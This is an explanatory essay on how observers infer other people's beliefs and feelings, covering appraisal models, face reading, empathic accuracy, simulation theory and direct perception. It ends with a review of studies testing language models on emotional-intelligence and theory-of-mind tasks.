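An observer who has estimated someone's beliefs and wishes can also run the planning model forwards to predict what that person will do. Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, describe an AI planner for a woman called Alice, who fears crowds and walks to work because she believes that every bus is full. A planner that represents both her belief and the fact that one bus is empty could suggest that bus. But they assume that the planner already has a good estimate of her preferences, which is the hard part to obtain.

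None of these results shows that people do the calculations in their heads. The models describe which conclusions follow from the evidence and the observer's assumptions, and people might reach similar conclusions by a shortcut. A good fit also does not settle the debate between theory-theory and simulation theory. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers may interpret other people's actions by running their own planning machinery in reverse. An observer who did this would not need a separate theory of how people plan, but she would still need to know what the other person believes and wants.

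### From wishes and beliefs to feelings

An observer who knows that the friend wanted to keep her job and believes she has lost it must still infer how she feels. The usual link from wishes and beliefs to feelings is appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event against their goals and expectations, which gives rise to an emotion. Psychologists developed appraisal theories to explain people's own emotions. Ong, Zaki and Goodman propose in *Affective cognition* (2015) that observers use similar reasoning to infer the emotions of others.

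They begin by arguing that nobody could remember the emotional effect of every possible event. But spilling a coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle all involve unexpectedly losing something, and an observer who notices this can predict a similar reaction to each.

They tested the idea with a gambling game in which a character spins a wheel for money and observers judge how the character feels. They considered several features of the result, including the amount won, how close the wheel came to a better or worse result, and the prediction error, which is the amount won minus the wheel's average payout. For example, winning $100 is exciting for someone who expected $50 but disappointing for someone who expected $200.

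People mind a disappointment more than they enjoy a pleasant surprise of the same size, and a model can represent this by including both the prediction error and its absolute size. Suppose happiness changes by *a* × error + *b* × |error|, where *b* is negative. Each dollar of a good surprise then raises happiness by *a* + *b*, and each dollar of a bad one lowers it by a larger amount, *a* − *b*. According to a later summary in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023), the amount won, the prediction error and its absolute size were enough to capture observers' predictions of eight emotions.

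If observers have a theory of emotion, they should be able to use it to infer outcomes from feelings as well as to predict feelings from outcomes. Ong and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment in which people saw how the character felt and judged what the wheel had probably landed on. Bayes' rule specifies how these judgements should relate to predictions of feelings, and people's answers closely tracked the model's.

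In a lottery, the character makes no decisions and deals with nobody else, so Houlihan and colleagues moved to a British television game show, *Golden Balls*. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they each take half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of the audience and may promise each other to split.

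The model works in three stages. It first uses inverse planning to infer, from a player's choice, what the player expected the opponent to do and what the player cares about. These concerns are money, not taking more than a fair share, not ending up worse off than the other player, and how the audience will judge those motives. The second stage calculates appraisals of how good the result is by the player's values, how far it differs from what the player expected, and how much better or worse things would have been if either player had chosen differently. The third stage turns the appraisals into predictions for 20 emotions, using weights fitted to the predictions of 554 observers.

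They then compared the model's predictions with those of 1,512 other observers, who predicted the feelings of 20 fictional players after seeing a photograph, a short description and the result of the game. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.854. The score fell to 0.762 when the researchers stopped the model from inferring anything from the player's choice, and to 0.663 when they let it consider only money.

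The observers did not predict players' emotions from their winnings alone. A player whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, but observers predicted more envy and contempt if that player had split, and more guilt if the player had also tried to steal. For a given pot, they expected about as much joy from a player who had shared it as from one who had stolen all of it and so won twice as much.

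Observers also adjusted their predictions to the person. They thought a software engineer at Google cared more about being taken advantage of than a city councillor about to run for higher office did, even when both had chosen to split. They also expected the engineer to be more envious when the opponent stole. The model captured such adjustments less well, with a score of 0.439, but the two reduced versions barely captured them (0.089 and 0.116). The researchers helped the model by giving it other people's ratings of what each player valued. Observers disagreed about many of the players, which limits how well any model could do.

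The study covers only feelings about a known result, so it leaves out hope and fear. The friend at the lunch is mostly scared about what comes next, so a model of her would need to include her expectations about rent and job interviews as well as her reaction to the news.

Houlihan and colleagues also compared the model with observers' judgments rather than with what the people being judged actually felt. They were studying the theory that observers use, whether or not it is correct. If everyone wrongly believed that people who steal the pot feel guilty, a perfect model of observers would reproduce the mistake.

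Some evidence suggests that appraisals partly predict the emotions people report. Houlihan and colleagues cite work on 6,000 real-life events in which a computer program used human ratings of 25 features of each event to predict which of 14 emotions the person had reported. It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

### How much a face adds

An observer usually has more to go on than the event itself. The friend's face is also visible, and on one long-standing view it should settle the matter, because facial expressions broadcast emotion in much the same way everywhere. But an Olympic champion may cry on the podium. Ong and colleagues argue that observers treat the face as one more piece of evidence:

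P(emotion | event, face) ∝ P(face | emotion) × P(emotion | event)

This is the same calculation as in the lunch example, except that the event provides the prior and the face replaces "I'm fine". It also needs a similar independence assumption, that the event affects the face only through the emotion. That assumption fails if the champion is smiling for the photographers. In their third experiment, observers saw the result of the gamble and the character's face. In the fourth, they had the result and something the character said. In both experiments, the combined model matched people's judgements better than models that used only one kind of evidence.

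How much an observer can infer from a face depends on how closely facial expressions correspond to feelings. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the research, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But facial expressions of anger vary a lot between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. Similar expressions also accompany different emotions, and a scowl can come from hard thinking as well as anger.

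Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in ten people in an office is angry, and that angry people scowl 30% of the time while everyone else scowls 10% of the time. If somebody scowls, the chance that they are angry rises from 10% to 25%, so they are still probably not angry. If they don't scowl, the chance falls only to about 8%. The friend's calm face therefore gives a listener only weak evidence that she isn't angry, which is not enough to rule it out.

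Strong feelings don't necessarily make faces easier to read. Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers could tell the winners from the losers when they saw only the body, but not when they saw only the face.

This is a problem for anyone, human or machine, who tries to read emotions from expressions alone. It is less of a problem for a longtime friend, who may have noticed that she goes expressionless when she is upset and can use likelihoods that fit her rather than people in general.

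### How well people read one another

The psychologist William Ickes developed the best-known way of measuring empathic accuracy. A camera records two people talking. One of them, the target, then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. An observer watches the same recording, paused at the same moments, and writes down what they think the target was thinking or feeling. Independent raters award points for how closely each guess matches the target's own account, and the observer's score is the percentage of available points they earn.

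People score lower on the test than most would expect. By Ickes's estimates, strangers average about 20%, and close friends and married couples about 35% at best. The test asks for the content of particular thoughts, so an observer who sees that a friend is worried but doesn't guess that she is thinking about the rent would lose points. Low scores therefore don't mean that people usually misread basic emotions.

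Knowing someone helps people infer what that person thinks and feels, as the difference between strangers and friends suggests. Wanting to be right also helps. In one set of studies, women read their partners better than men did, but the difference became much smaller when the researchers paid participants for correct answers. Much of the original difference therefore seems to have come from effort.

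People can also be motivated to misread others. Couples read each other less accurately when their relationship feels under threat, for instance while one partner is judging how attractive someone else is. Ickes and his colleagues also found that men who were more likely to be aggressive towards their wives were worse than others at reading women they had never met, and too ready to interpret the women's thoughts as critical or rejecting. In Bayesian terms, their prior for criticism was probably too high, so even ordinary remarks seemed critical to them. The studies cannot show whether the misreading leads to the aggression or the other way round.

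All these scores measure accuracy against the target's own report, which may be wrong. The target writes it after the conversation, while watching a recording, and may be reconstructing a feeling instead of remembering it. Targets may leave out embarrassing thoughts, and some have difficulty naming their emotions (alexithymia). The target may also share the observer's mistaken assumptions, as in Nisbett and Bellows's study.

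An observer can also score points without inferring anything from the person's behavior. Most people who have just lost a job worry about money, so an observer who writes "worried about money" at every pause will sometimes be right about someone they have hardly watched. This is a sensible use of a prior, but it will miss the person who is secretly relieved.

Researchers have no better standard than the target's own report. They can check it against other evidence, such as what the target said at the time or did afterwards, but that evidence needs interpreting too.

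## Whether inference is enough to understand another person

Baker and his colleagues suggest that observers may interpret other people's actions with the mental processes they use to plan their own. Observers who do this are simulating other people rather than applying a theory about them. Defenders of simulation theory argue that people have little need for a theory of how minds work, because they can use their own minds as models. Other philosophers object to both simulation theory and the theory-theory because both assume that other people's feelings are hidden.

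### Using one's own mind as a model

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern version of simulation theory in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later developed it in the most detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains how it differs from the theory-theory with an example from two of its critics, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols. Someone who wants to know how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather can work it out from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and see what it does. People who want to predict one another don't need to build a model, because they can use their own minds as one.

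Suppose the listener at Batson's lunch wonders whether the friend will go back to the office that afternoon. The listener first sets aside any beliefs and wishes that the friend doesn't share. They then pretend to believe, as she does, that she has lost her job and her colleagues know it, and to want, as she does, not to cry in front of them. They feed these pretend states into the decision-making system they would use to plan their own afternoon, and it produces a decision to go home. This decision is also pretend, so the listener doesn't act on it. Philosophers describe the system as running "off-line". The listener then attributes the decision to the friend and expects her to go home.

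A theory-theorist would say that the listener relied on a tacit generalisation, roughly that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. A simulation theorist replies that the listener's own decision-making already works this way, so the listener doesn't need to store a description of it.

On the definition the entry adopts, one mental state simulates another if it resembles that state in significant respects and comes from re-using the same kind of mechanism. This is narrower than computer simulation, which can run entirely on stored information. Picturing a banana that someone else is looking at seems to count as simulation in the entry's sense. Some patients with brain damage lose awareness of the left half of what they see and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine, which suggests that seeing and picturing share mechanisms. Someone who worked out the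 same image from a detailed knowledge of vision would be using a theory instead.

Simulation theorists disagree about what happens after the pretend state appears. In Goldman's account, the observer simulates the state, looks inward to identify what kind of state it is, and attributes it to the other person. Peter Carruthers objects that if reading other people's minds depends on reading one's own, some people should have lost the ability to read others but kept the ability to read themselves, and he finds no such cases.

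Gordon avoids this difficulty by leaving out introspection. On his account, the listener imagines *being* the friend. To find out whether she believes that her firm will give her a reference, the listener, still imagining this, asks whether the firm will give her one. If the answer is yes, the listener concludes that she believes it will. This works well for beliefs, but Carruthers points out that it is hard to extend to goals, intentions and fears. That is a serious gap in an account of empathy, since the listener most needs to know what the friend is afraid of.

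### Which of her thoughts matter

Heal's best-known argument for simulation concerns relevance. The friend has countless beliefs, about the price of milk, her sister's divorce and the capital of Peru, and hardly any of them affect whether she will go back to the office. But if she remembers that her only photographs of her father are in her desk, that belief could change her decision. Nobody could list which beliefs matter in which situations, because almost any belief could matter in some situation. Yet people constantly cope with this problem when they make their own decisions. Heal concludes that they use the same ability to understand other people's reasoning.

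The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy describes how Karsten Stueber develops this argument. A belief and a desire explain an action only if they were the person's reasons for it, and that depends on what else the person thinks. Stueber argues that an observer can recognise reasons only by re-enacting the person's thinking. He calls this re-enactive empathy and distinguishes it from basic empathy, the quick recognition of an emotion in a face or a goal in a movement.

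The same problem affects simple generalisations. Someone who knows that little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and sees him find one, can conclude without simulation that he is happy. But people also recognise exceptions to the generalisation that nobody has told them about. Jimmy might not be happy if he found the dollar in the coat of a grandfather who had just died. Simulation theorists suggest that people notice this by imagining themselves in Jimmy's position, even when they appear to be following a rule.

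This is a good argument against the idea that people derive every prediction from stored psychological laws. It is less effective against a theory-theorist who accepts that people can use their general reasoning on other people's problems. The listener can work out what is likely to happen in the office by thinking about offices, and then use a theory of mind to work out what the friend expects. The argument also relies on nobody having written down rules of relevance. But people judge relevance in their own lives by means nobody fully understands, and they might have learned to judge it for others in a similar way.

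Heal's argument also concerns thinking rather than feeling. A listener could re-enact the friend's reasoning about her afternoon while feeling perfectly cheerful.

Heal herself limits simulation to cases in which one thought leads intelligibly to another. An observer can simulate someone's decision to call a restaurant if she wants sushi and believes she can order it there. But to predict how a drug will affect her, the observer needs to know what the drug does. Similarly, a listener can simulate the friend's fear about the rent, because it follows from what she believes and wants, but cannot discover by simulation that a new medicine is making her tearful.

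### Mistakes that each theory predicts

Daniel Dennett argued that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines happening next depends on what he knows about bridges. He asked why imagining being another person should be any different.

Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble one another in a way they do not resemble bridges, so one person can run the same process as another without knowing how it works. Frank Jackson replied that anyone who does this must assume that people are alike, which is itself a small psychological theory. But the method works as long as people are alike, whether or not anyone knows it.

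That answer works only as far as people are alike. Suppose an observer is trying to predict how an acquaintance will vote, and one candidate seems to the observer the obvious choice. The observer may then remember what the acquaintance has said, how he dresses or what he eats, and try to imagine how someone like that would see the choice. Theory-theorists can fairly ask how the observer knows what those habits indicate. "People who talk like that tend to vote for the other candidate" looks like part of a theory. A simulation theorist could say that the observer is getting into character, as an actor does, rather than applying a rule. But actors also need to know something about the people they play, and they need to know more when the character is very different from them, such as a medieval knight.

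Since adjusting for differences takes effort, simulation theory predicts that people will often fail to do it and will attribute their own states to others. People do make such mistakes, including the "curse of knowledge", in which they assume that others know what they know. Theory-theorists can explain this too, for example by supposing that the theory includes a default assumption that people know obvious facts. The simulationist explanation is simpler, though, because a simulation run without adjustment would produce the mistake.

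The mispredictions that Nichols, Stich and their colleagues describe are of the opposite kind, because people would have predicted correctly if they had used their own minds as a model. Their standard example is a 1970s experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer arranged for office workers to buy lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket, while others were handed one. When later asked to sell their tickets, those who had chosen wanted more than four times as much on average. People who hear about the experiment generally don't expect this result, although their own decision-making should have the same quirk.

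Simulation theorists reply that the predictors may have started from the wrong inputs. Hearing that someone chose a lottery ticket is a poor substitute for choosing one, and a brief description may leave out something the effect depends on. This is plausible for the lottery, but if simulation theorists can blame any wrong prediction on bad inputs, their theory becomes very hard to test. Theory-theorists can similarly add an assumption to the tacit theory whenever people make an unexpected mistake. Neither kind of mistake therefore decides between the two accounts, although together they suggest that people use both simulation and a tacit theory.

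### Patients who lose disgust

Goldman also uses evidence from brain damage to argue for simulation. He and Chandra Sripada collected cases in which people who had lost the ability to feel fear, disgust or anger also had trouble recognising that emotion in other people's faces. If people identify an emotion in a face by having a faint version of it themselves, losing the emotion should also damage their ability to recognise it.

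The background to this argument is the discovery of mirror neurons. In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma found that some neurons in a monkey's brain fired both when the monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter grasp one. Later work suggested that human brains have similar mechanisms for actions and some feelings. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Wicker and colleagues, participants watched videos of disgusted faces and then inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, responded particularly to both the faces and the smells.

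This overlap does not show that the response in the insula helps anyone recognise disgust. Wicker and his colleagues did not ask participants to identify what the people in the videos felt. Critics such as Gregory Hickok and Pierre Jacob argue that, at least for actions, mirroring may come after an observer has understood what someone is doing. Studies of pain also suggest that the response depends partly on what the observer already thinks, since it varies with how close the observer feels to the person in pain and whether the observer thinks the pain is deserved.

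Patients with damage to the insula provide a better test. Goldman relied on two, known as NK and B, who were selectively bad at recognising disgust in faces. Barlassina (2012), in *Simulation is not enough*, accepts Goldman's conclusion but points out that the evidence about what these patients felt is weak. The evidence for B came from researchers' everyday dealings with the patient. The evidence for NK came from a questionnaire about disgusting situations, which may measure what people know about disgust more than whether they feel it.

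Barlassina finds better evidence in Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that gradually damages the brain. In one study, people with the disease responded abnormally to vomit-like smells and to a mixture of ketchup and yogurt. Their general sense of smell was no worse than the comparison group's, and the two groups rated pleasant smells and tastes similarly. Other studies found that people with Huntington's had great difficulty recognising disgusted faces. Some carriers of the gene who have no symptoms yet have the same difficulty, and it is more severe in carriers whose anterior insula has shrunk more.

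These results fit Goldman's account but do not prove it. The insula could contribute separately to feeling disgust and to recognising disgusted faces. Damage to it would then impair both abilities even if neither depended on the other. Yousefi Heris argues against the simulationist interpretation for all three emotions.

Researchers have also tested whether people need to imitate a facial expression to recognise it. Making an expression tends to produce a weak version of the emotion, so covert imitation could tell the observer what the other person feels. But *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that people born unable to make facial expressions can still recognise them normally. One of the paper's reviewers objected that Goldman and Sripada had never claimed such simulation was necessary. The reviewer also noted that people learn to tell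 thousands of bird species apart without imitating them. The finding is evidence that imitation isn't necessary, but observers might still feel a trace of an emotion such as disgust without imitating the expression, even covertly.

A study by Hillel Aviezer and colleagues (2009) shows the limits of the argument from paired deficits. They tested 21 people in the early stages of Huntington's disease. The participants were severely impaired at recognising disgust from a face alone. But when they saw a picture of a man holding dirty underwear, with his face removed, they identified his disgust about as well as healthy people did.

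Barlassina argues that the patients inferred the man's disgust from knowing what disgusts people. It is hard to see how they could have imagined feeling disgust if the disease had damaged their ability to feel it. Copying the man's posture would not have helped much, because he would look much the same holding a pencil. In another study, every patient classified a picture of a cockroach crawling over leftover pizza as disgusting, and all but one did the same for a soiled toilet. However, they tended to classify pictures of injuries as sad or frightening, and they came up with fewer examples of disgusting situations than healthy people did.

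The patients could therefore identify an emotion they had difficulty feeling. But Huntington's usually begins in adulthood, so most of them had probably felt ordinary disgust for decades and could have learned from it what disgusts people. The study cannot show whether someone who had never felt disgust would do as well.

### Combining the two theories

Barlassina concludes that people recognise disgust in faces by simulation and in scenes by theory. A face alone can show that someone is disgusted, but usually not what disgusts them, while a scene often shows both.

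This is one of several hybrid accounts. In some, such as the one Nichols and Stich later defended, the tacit theory is central and simulation supplements it. In others, including Goldman's and Heal's, simulation is central and people rely on theory where simulation fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now accept that both play important roles, but the evidence does not establish how much each contributes.

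A hybrid account can be too flexible if it assigns every success to whichever method would explain it. Barlassina's account avoids this by predicting which abilities a particular kind of damage should spare. Heal's also predicts that simulation should fail when a state has a cause but no reason.

At the lunch, the listener would probably use both knowledge and imagination. They know that she rents her flat and has no savings because they have listened to her. They may find it easier to work out what she will do by imagining that they have the same problem. But if they would move back in with their parents, and she has not spoken to hers for years, they need their knowledge of her again to correct the result.

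### Seeing a feeling in a face

Theory-theorists and simulation theorists usually assume that mental states are invisible, and ask how an observer gets to them from visible behaviour. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which starts from careful description of experience, reject this assumption. Max Scheler argued in the early twentieth century that people normally see the anger in a reddening face, rather than seeing the redness and inferring the anger. This view, called direct perception, holds that people can perceive some of another person's feelings in the face, gesture or tone of voice that expresses them, without having to infer them.

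Scheler and Edith Stein agreed with Lipps that people do not know other minds by analogy with their own. Lipps had argued that people cannot even draw the analogy, because they would have to infer someone else's anger from their own while thinking of it as something completely different. But Scheler and Stein thought that inner imitation had a similar problem. If people know directly only their own feelings, imitating a face gives them another feeling of their own, and nothing in it explains why they should attribute it to somebody else. Stein instead described empathy as a basic kind of experience that cannot be reduced to imitation or inference. Dan Zahavi defends a version of this view today.

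Shaun Gallagher adds that people mostly understand one another while they are doing something together. The friend looks up, the listener leans forward, and she goes on talking. On his interaction theory, the listener's understanding consists largely in responding well from moment to moment. Observing a stranger and working out what he believes is a special case, though most experiments study it. Gallagher and Daniel Hutto argue that people understand more complicated actions by relying on familiar stories about why people act as they do. Most adults have heard many stories about redundancy and can make sense of the friend's behaviour by fitting it into one.

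In a 2011 paper, Pierre Jacob argued that defenders of direct perception face a dilemma. If they say that an emotion is nothing more than the behaviour that expresses it, then anyone who sees the behaviour sees the emotion, but this is behaviourism, which they reject. If they accept that the emotion is more than the behaviour, then the same behaviour could accompany different emotions, and an observer would have to make assumptions about the context to tell which one it was.

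The evidence on faces supports the second half of this dilemma, since a scowl can come from concentration as well as anger. A defender of direct perception can reply that people normally see a whole person in a situation, not a face by itself. That seems right as a description of experience. But the brain must then combine the face with the situation, and a theory-theorist can describe that process as a fast, unconscious inference. Direct perception could therefore be right about the experience and theory-theory about the process behind it.

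Jacob also argued that people don't learn to attribute beliefs through stories, since infants seem to attribute false beliefs before they can talk. This argument is now weaker because researchers have had a lot of trouble reproducing the infant studies.

Interaction theory does have an advantage that doesn't depend on this dispute. A listener who has misread the friend can say something, see her frown and try again, which isn't possible for someone watching a recording of her, as in Ickes's test of empathic accuracy.

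### Identifying a feeling and knowing what it is like

People who say that inference is not enough may mean that nobody can identify another person's feeling without feeling something similar, or that nobody can know what the feeling is like without having felt it. These two claims need different evidence.

The main evidence for the first claim is paired deficits, which support only a limited version of it. Feeling disgust may help people recognise it in a face, but the Huntington's patients could still recognise it from a scene. People can also identify feelings from what others tell them, and feeling scared along with the friend would not make the listener more certain that she is scared. Direct perception does not support the first claim, since Scheler and Stein thought that people can see an emotion without re-creating it.

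The second claim has more support from thought experiments. Thomas Nagel argued that people cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat. Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who knows all the science of colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and so seems not to know what it is like to see red. If so, she could know that someone else is seeing red, and predict what that person will do, without knowing what the experience is like. L. A. Paul argues that people without children are in a similar position when they try to imagine being a parent.

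These examples concern past experience. If Mary left the room and saw a tomato, she could close her eyes and still know what seeing red is like. A listener who was frightened about money ten years ago may know a good deal about what the friend is going through while feeling calm. So even if the second claim is true, it does not show that an observer must share the feeling at the time, as affective empathy requires.

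Knowing what an experience is like also comes in degrees. Mary supposedly has no idea what seeing red is like, but most people would say that someone who has never lost a job has some idea what losing one is like. That person has probably lost other things, worried about money or been rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what some philosophers call empathic scaffolding, in which people approximate an experience by building on simpler ones of their own. They can improve the approximation by listening to those who have had the experience, or through novels and films. This is one reason to record the testimony of Holocaust survivors, even though no listener will know what the camps were like as the survivors do.

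A feeling is not always easy to separate from the thoughts that go with it. To share a friend's outrage at an insult, a listener must see the remark as insulting, which takes some grasp of what she considers rude. Sometimes a person's reasons are so alien that an observer cannot re-enact them. Readers of a school shooter's manifesto may understand every sentence and still be unable to see how anyone could treat his stated motives as reasons for killing children. They can then rely only on generalisations, such as that isolated people sometimes become violent. The theory-theory explains how they can still say something true about him, but most people mean much more than this by understanding someone.

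The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe thinks simulation is the wrong remedy for such gaps. On his view, empathy requires openness to the possibility that another person's experience differs from one's own, often in ways the observer has not thought of. The observer explores the difference through attentive conversation with the other person and does not need to reproduce her experience. Suppose someone with severe depression says she feels hopeless. A listener who remembers a bad month may think they know what she means. But she may mean that she can no longer imagine anything getting better, which is different from expecting one thing to go badly. The listener will probably miss this if they rely only on their own memories, but they might learn it by asking her.

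Ratcliffe's account is a useful corrective to both theory-theory and simulation theory, since a listener's theory or simulation of an unusual person can be wrong. But it doesn't replace them, because when that person answers a question, the listener can understand the answer only by using what they already know about people and what they can imagine.

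## How accurately language models read people

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) traces machines designed to respond to people's feelings to the early 1990s, when computers handled language badly and researchers concentrated on faces, voices and posture. The robot Kismet reacted to people by changing its stance, tone and expression. The Sensitive Artificial Listener, an on-screen character, took in a speaker's video and voice and responded in real time. Many of these systems ran on rules that researchers had taken from psychology, including appraisal theories, and a separate component decided how to respond to the detected emotion. The designers of MAX, a game-playing character, chose the rules it followed, but it cheered when people beat it, which players found strange in an opponent.

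Developers don't write such rules for a large language model. They train it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* describes emotional competence as something that may emerge in these systems without anyone building it in. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to expect this. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that can tell them apart will predict their words better.

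A chatbot talking to Batson's friend might have only her typed words to go on. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, point out that these can reveal a lot through hedging, abrupt sentences, repetition, or the gap between what she asks about and what she keeps coming back to. They say the chatbot detects her mood by pattern association rather than perception. That may be right, but the chatbot differs less from people than this suggests, because Lewis's platitudes are also associations between situations, feelings and behaviour, and theory-theorists think people use them to read one another. The model's accuracy depends on how good its associations are and whether they hold up in new cases.

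### Scores on tests written for people

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. In one test, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, the test-taker reads about an event and chooses the emotion that the person involved most likely feels. For example, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. In other tests, the test-taker chooses what to do about a feeling. In one item, a colleague says he is losing his job and starts to cry, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes.

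The models gave the right answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average.

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, tested eleven models and also concluded that large ones consistently outperform humans at cognitive empathy. In their most striking result, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got the maximum score of 4 in every category of a set of stories about misunderstandings, white lies, persuasion and double bluffs. But the humans in this comparison were children, and the best group, British eight-year-olds, averaged about 2.5.

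The choice of comparison group matters for adults too. Both teams used the emotion-understanding test that includes the item about Alfonso and took their human scores from earlier publications.

| Who took the test | Average score (out of 1) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | Williams and Rosman |
| Six models together | 0.78 | Schlegel and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | Williams and Rosman |
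| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 | Williams and Rosman |
| 118 psychology students in Sydney | 0.71 | Williams and Rosman |
| 200 undergraduates in Australia | 0.60 | Schlegel and colleagues |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, a very small model | 0.24 | Williams and Rosman |

Random guessing would score about 0.20. The six models lead one group of students by 18 points and the other by 7, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ties with the Sydney students. The large models do well on this test, but the size of their lead over people depends on the comparison group.

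Scores also depend on how researchers give the test. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* compared three ways of giving GPT-3.5 the same test, including one in which the model appraised the situation before answering, and found that its scores differed.

### Reading faces

The models' results on pictures varied much more. Williams and Rosman showed models pictures of people's eyes and had them identify one of six emotions. GPT-4o averaged 0.83, compared with 0.67 for 200 master's students in Milan, though the difference was not statistically significant. It recognised every sad and surprised item but only half of the fearful ones, on which the students did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.40. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the students on anger but recognised only 6% of the happy items.

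In a *Royal Society Open Science* study, Márquez-Pedregal, Pantaleón-Menéndez and Delgado Ben Mohatar showed whole faces to 230 people and five models and asked about more complicated states. According to Francisco de Vitoria University, where the team ran the experiment, the eight images were three portraits by Velázquez and five photographs, including ones of Eisenhower and Picasso. Each came with a two-choice question, such as whether the person showed trust or threat, or regret or satisfaction.

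The researchers then grouped the participants and models by how much their answers overlapped. ChatGPT-4o, Grok and Gemini gave answers similar to people's. Mistral's answers partly matched people's, and Claude's differed more, particularly on trust and threat.

The test is small, with only eight images, and tossing a coin for each would match the majority on four of them on average. The human participants were all between 19 and 28 and shared a language and culture. Some of the sitters are also famous, and a model that recognises Eisenhower may be relying on information about him instead of his face.

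A more basic problem is that nobody knows the right answers. The researchers could not ask Velázquez's sitters about their feelings, so they measured whether the models' answers matched people's, which may all be wrong. Measuring agreement is still useful, because a robot that classifies a face as threatening when people find it friendly will behave strangely, whatever the person with that face feels.

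### What counts as a right answer

The written tests describe fictional people such as Alfonso, so their answer keys come from theory rather than from a real person's feelings. The answers to the emotion-understanding test are based on appraisal theory. Relief is correct because the theory links it to the end of something unpleasant. The key for the item about the crying colleague comes from a theory of conflict management with five strategies, including accommodating the other person and avoiding the problem. Each strategy is the correct answer to four of the twenty items.

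A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with psychologists about what people in such situations generally feel or ought to do. According to theory-theory, people need this kind of knowledge to understand one another. But it isn't the same as knowing what a particular person is thinking, so the models' 81% is not comparable with the roughly 20% that strangers score on Ickes's test of empathic accuracy.

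In Bayesian terms, the written tests mostly measure how good a model's priors are, because each item gives all the relevant information in two or three sentences and the typical reaction is the correct answer. If Batson's friend were secretly relieved, even a model with excellent priors would misjudge her at first and would have to correct its guess using what she said next.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, object to single-reply tests on similar grounds. A person's state shows only weakly in text and changes during a conversation, and people in distress often deny it or avoid talking about it. They instead test chatbots in conversations with a simulated user, played by a language model, with a personality, memories and a crisis derived from real conversations. A second model acts as judge and estimates how the user's state changes from turn to turn. This can detect a chatbot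 that sounds sympathetic in every reply but steadily loses track of what is wrong. The disadvantage is that the simulated user is also a language model, which a chatbot may read more accurately than it would a human.

### Memorised answers and altered stories

Anyone can download the items of the older emotional-intelligence tests, and the classic theory-of-mind stories appear in many papers and textbooks. A language model may have been trained on them, in which case it could answer correctly from memory.

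Schlegel and colleagues tried to address this by having ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the answers. They gave the old and new versions to 467 people, who found them equally difficult. Other participants judged that 88% of the new scenarios weren't especially similar to any of the old ones. Writing a good question with a defensible answer takes more than recalling an old one, so this is better evidence of general knowledge than the scores are. It isn't conclusive, though, because the researchers first told the model the answers to the items it had got wrong, and they revised their instructions until the new items had the right form. People's scores on the two versions also correlated at only 0.46, so the new tests don't rank people quite as the originals do.

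Another approach is to change a familiar story slightly, so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman did this with false-belief tasks that GPT-3.5 could pass. In one task, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn but can't see inside, so she will think it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that she would expect chocolate. It made the same mistake in another version, where Sam could not read.

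These failures suggested that GPT-3.5 had learned how such stories usually end without learning why. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, then wrote 40 new tasks, each with control versions in which the character knows the truth. A model passed a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model with 250 people on a wider range of tests, including hints, irony and faux pas, in which a speaker hurts someone without meaning to. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on everything except faux pas, where it tended to answer that there wasn't enough information to tell whether the speaker knew the remark would hurt. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it answered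 correctly. Its low score therefore came from caution rather than an inability to see what the speaker knew, so failed items, like passed ones, can give a wrong picture of what a model can do.

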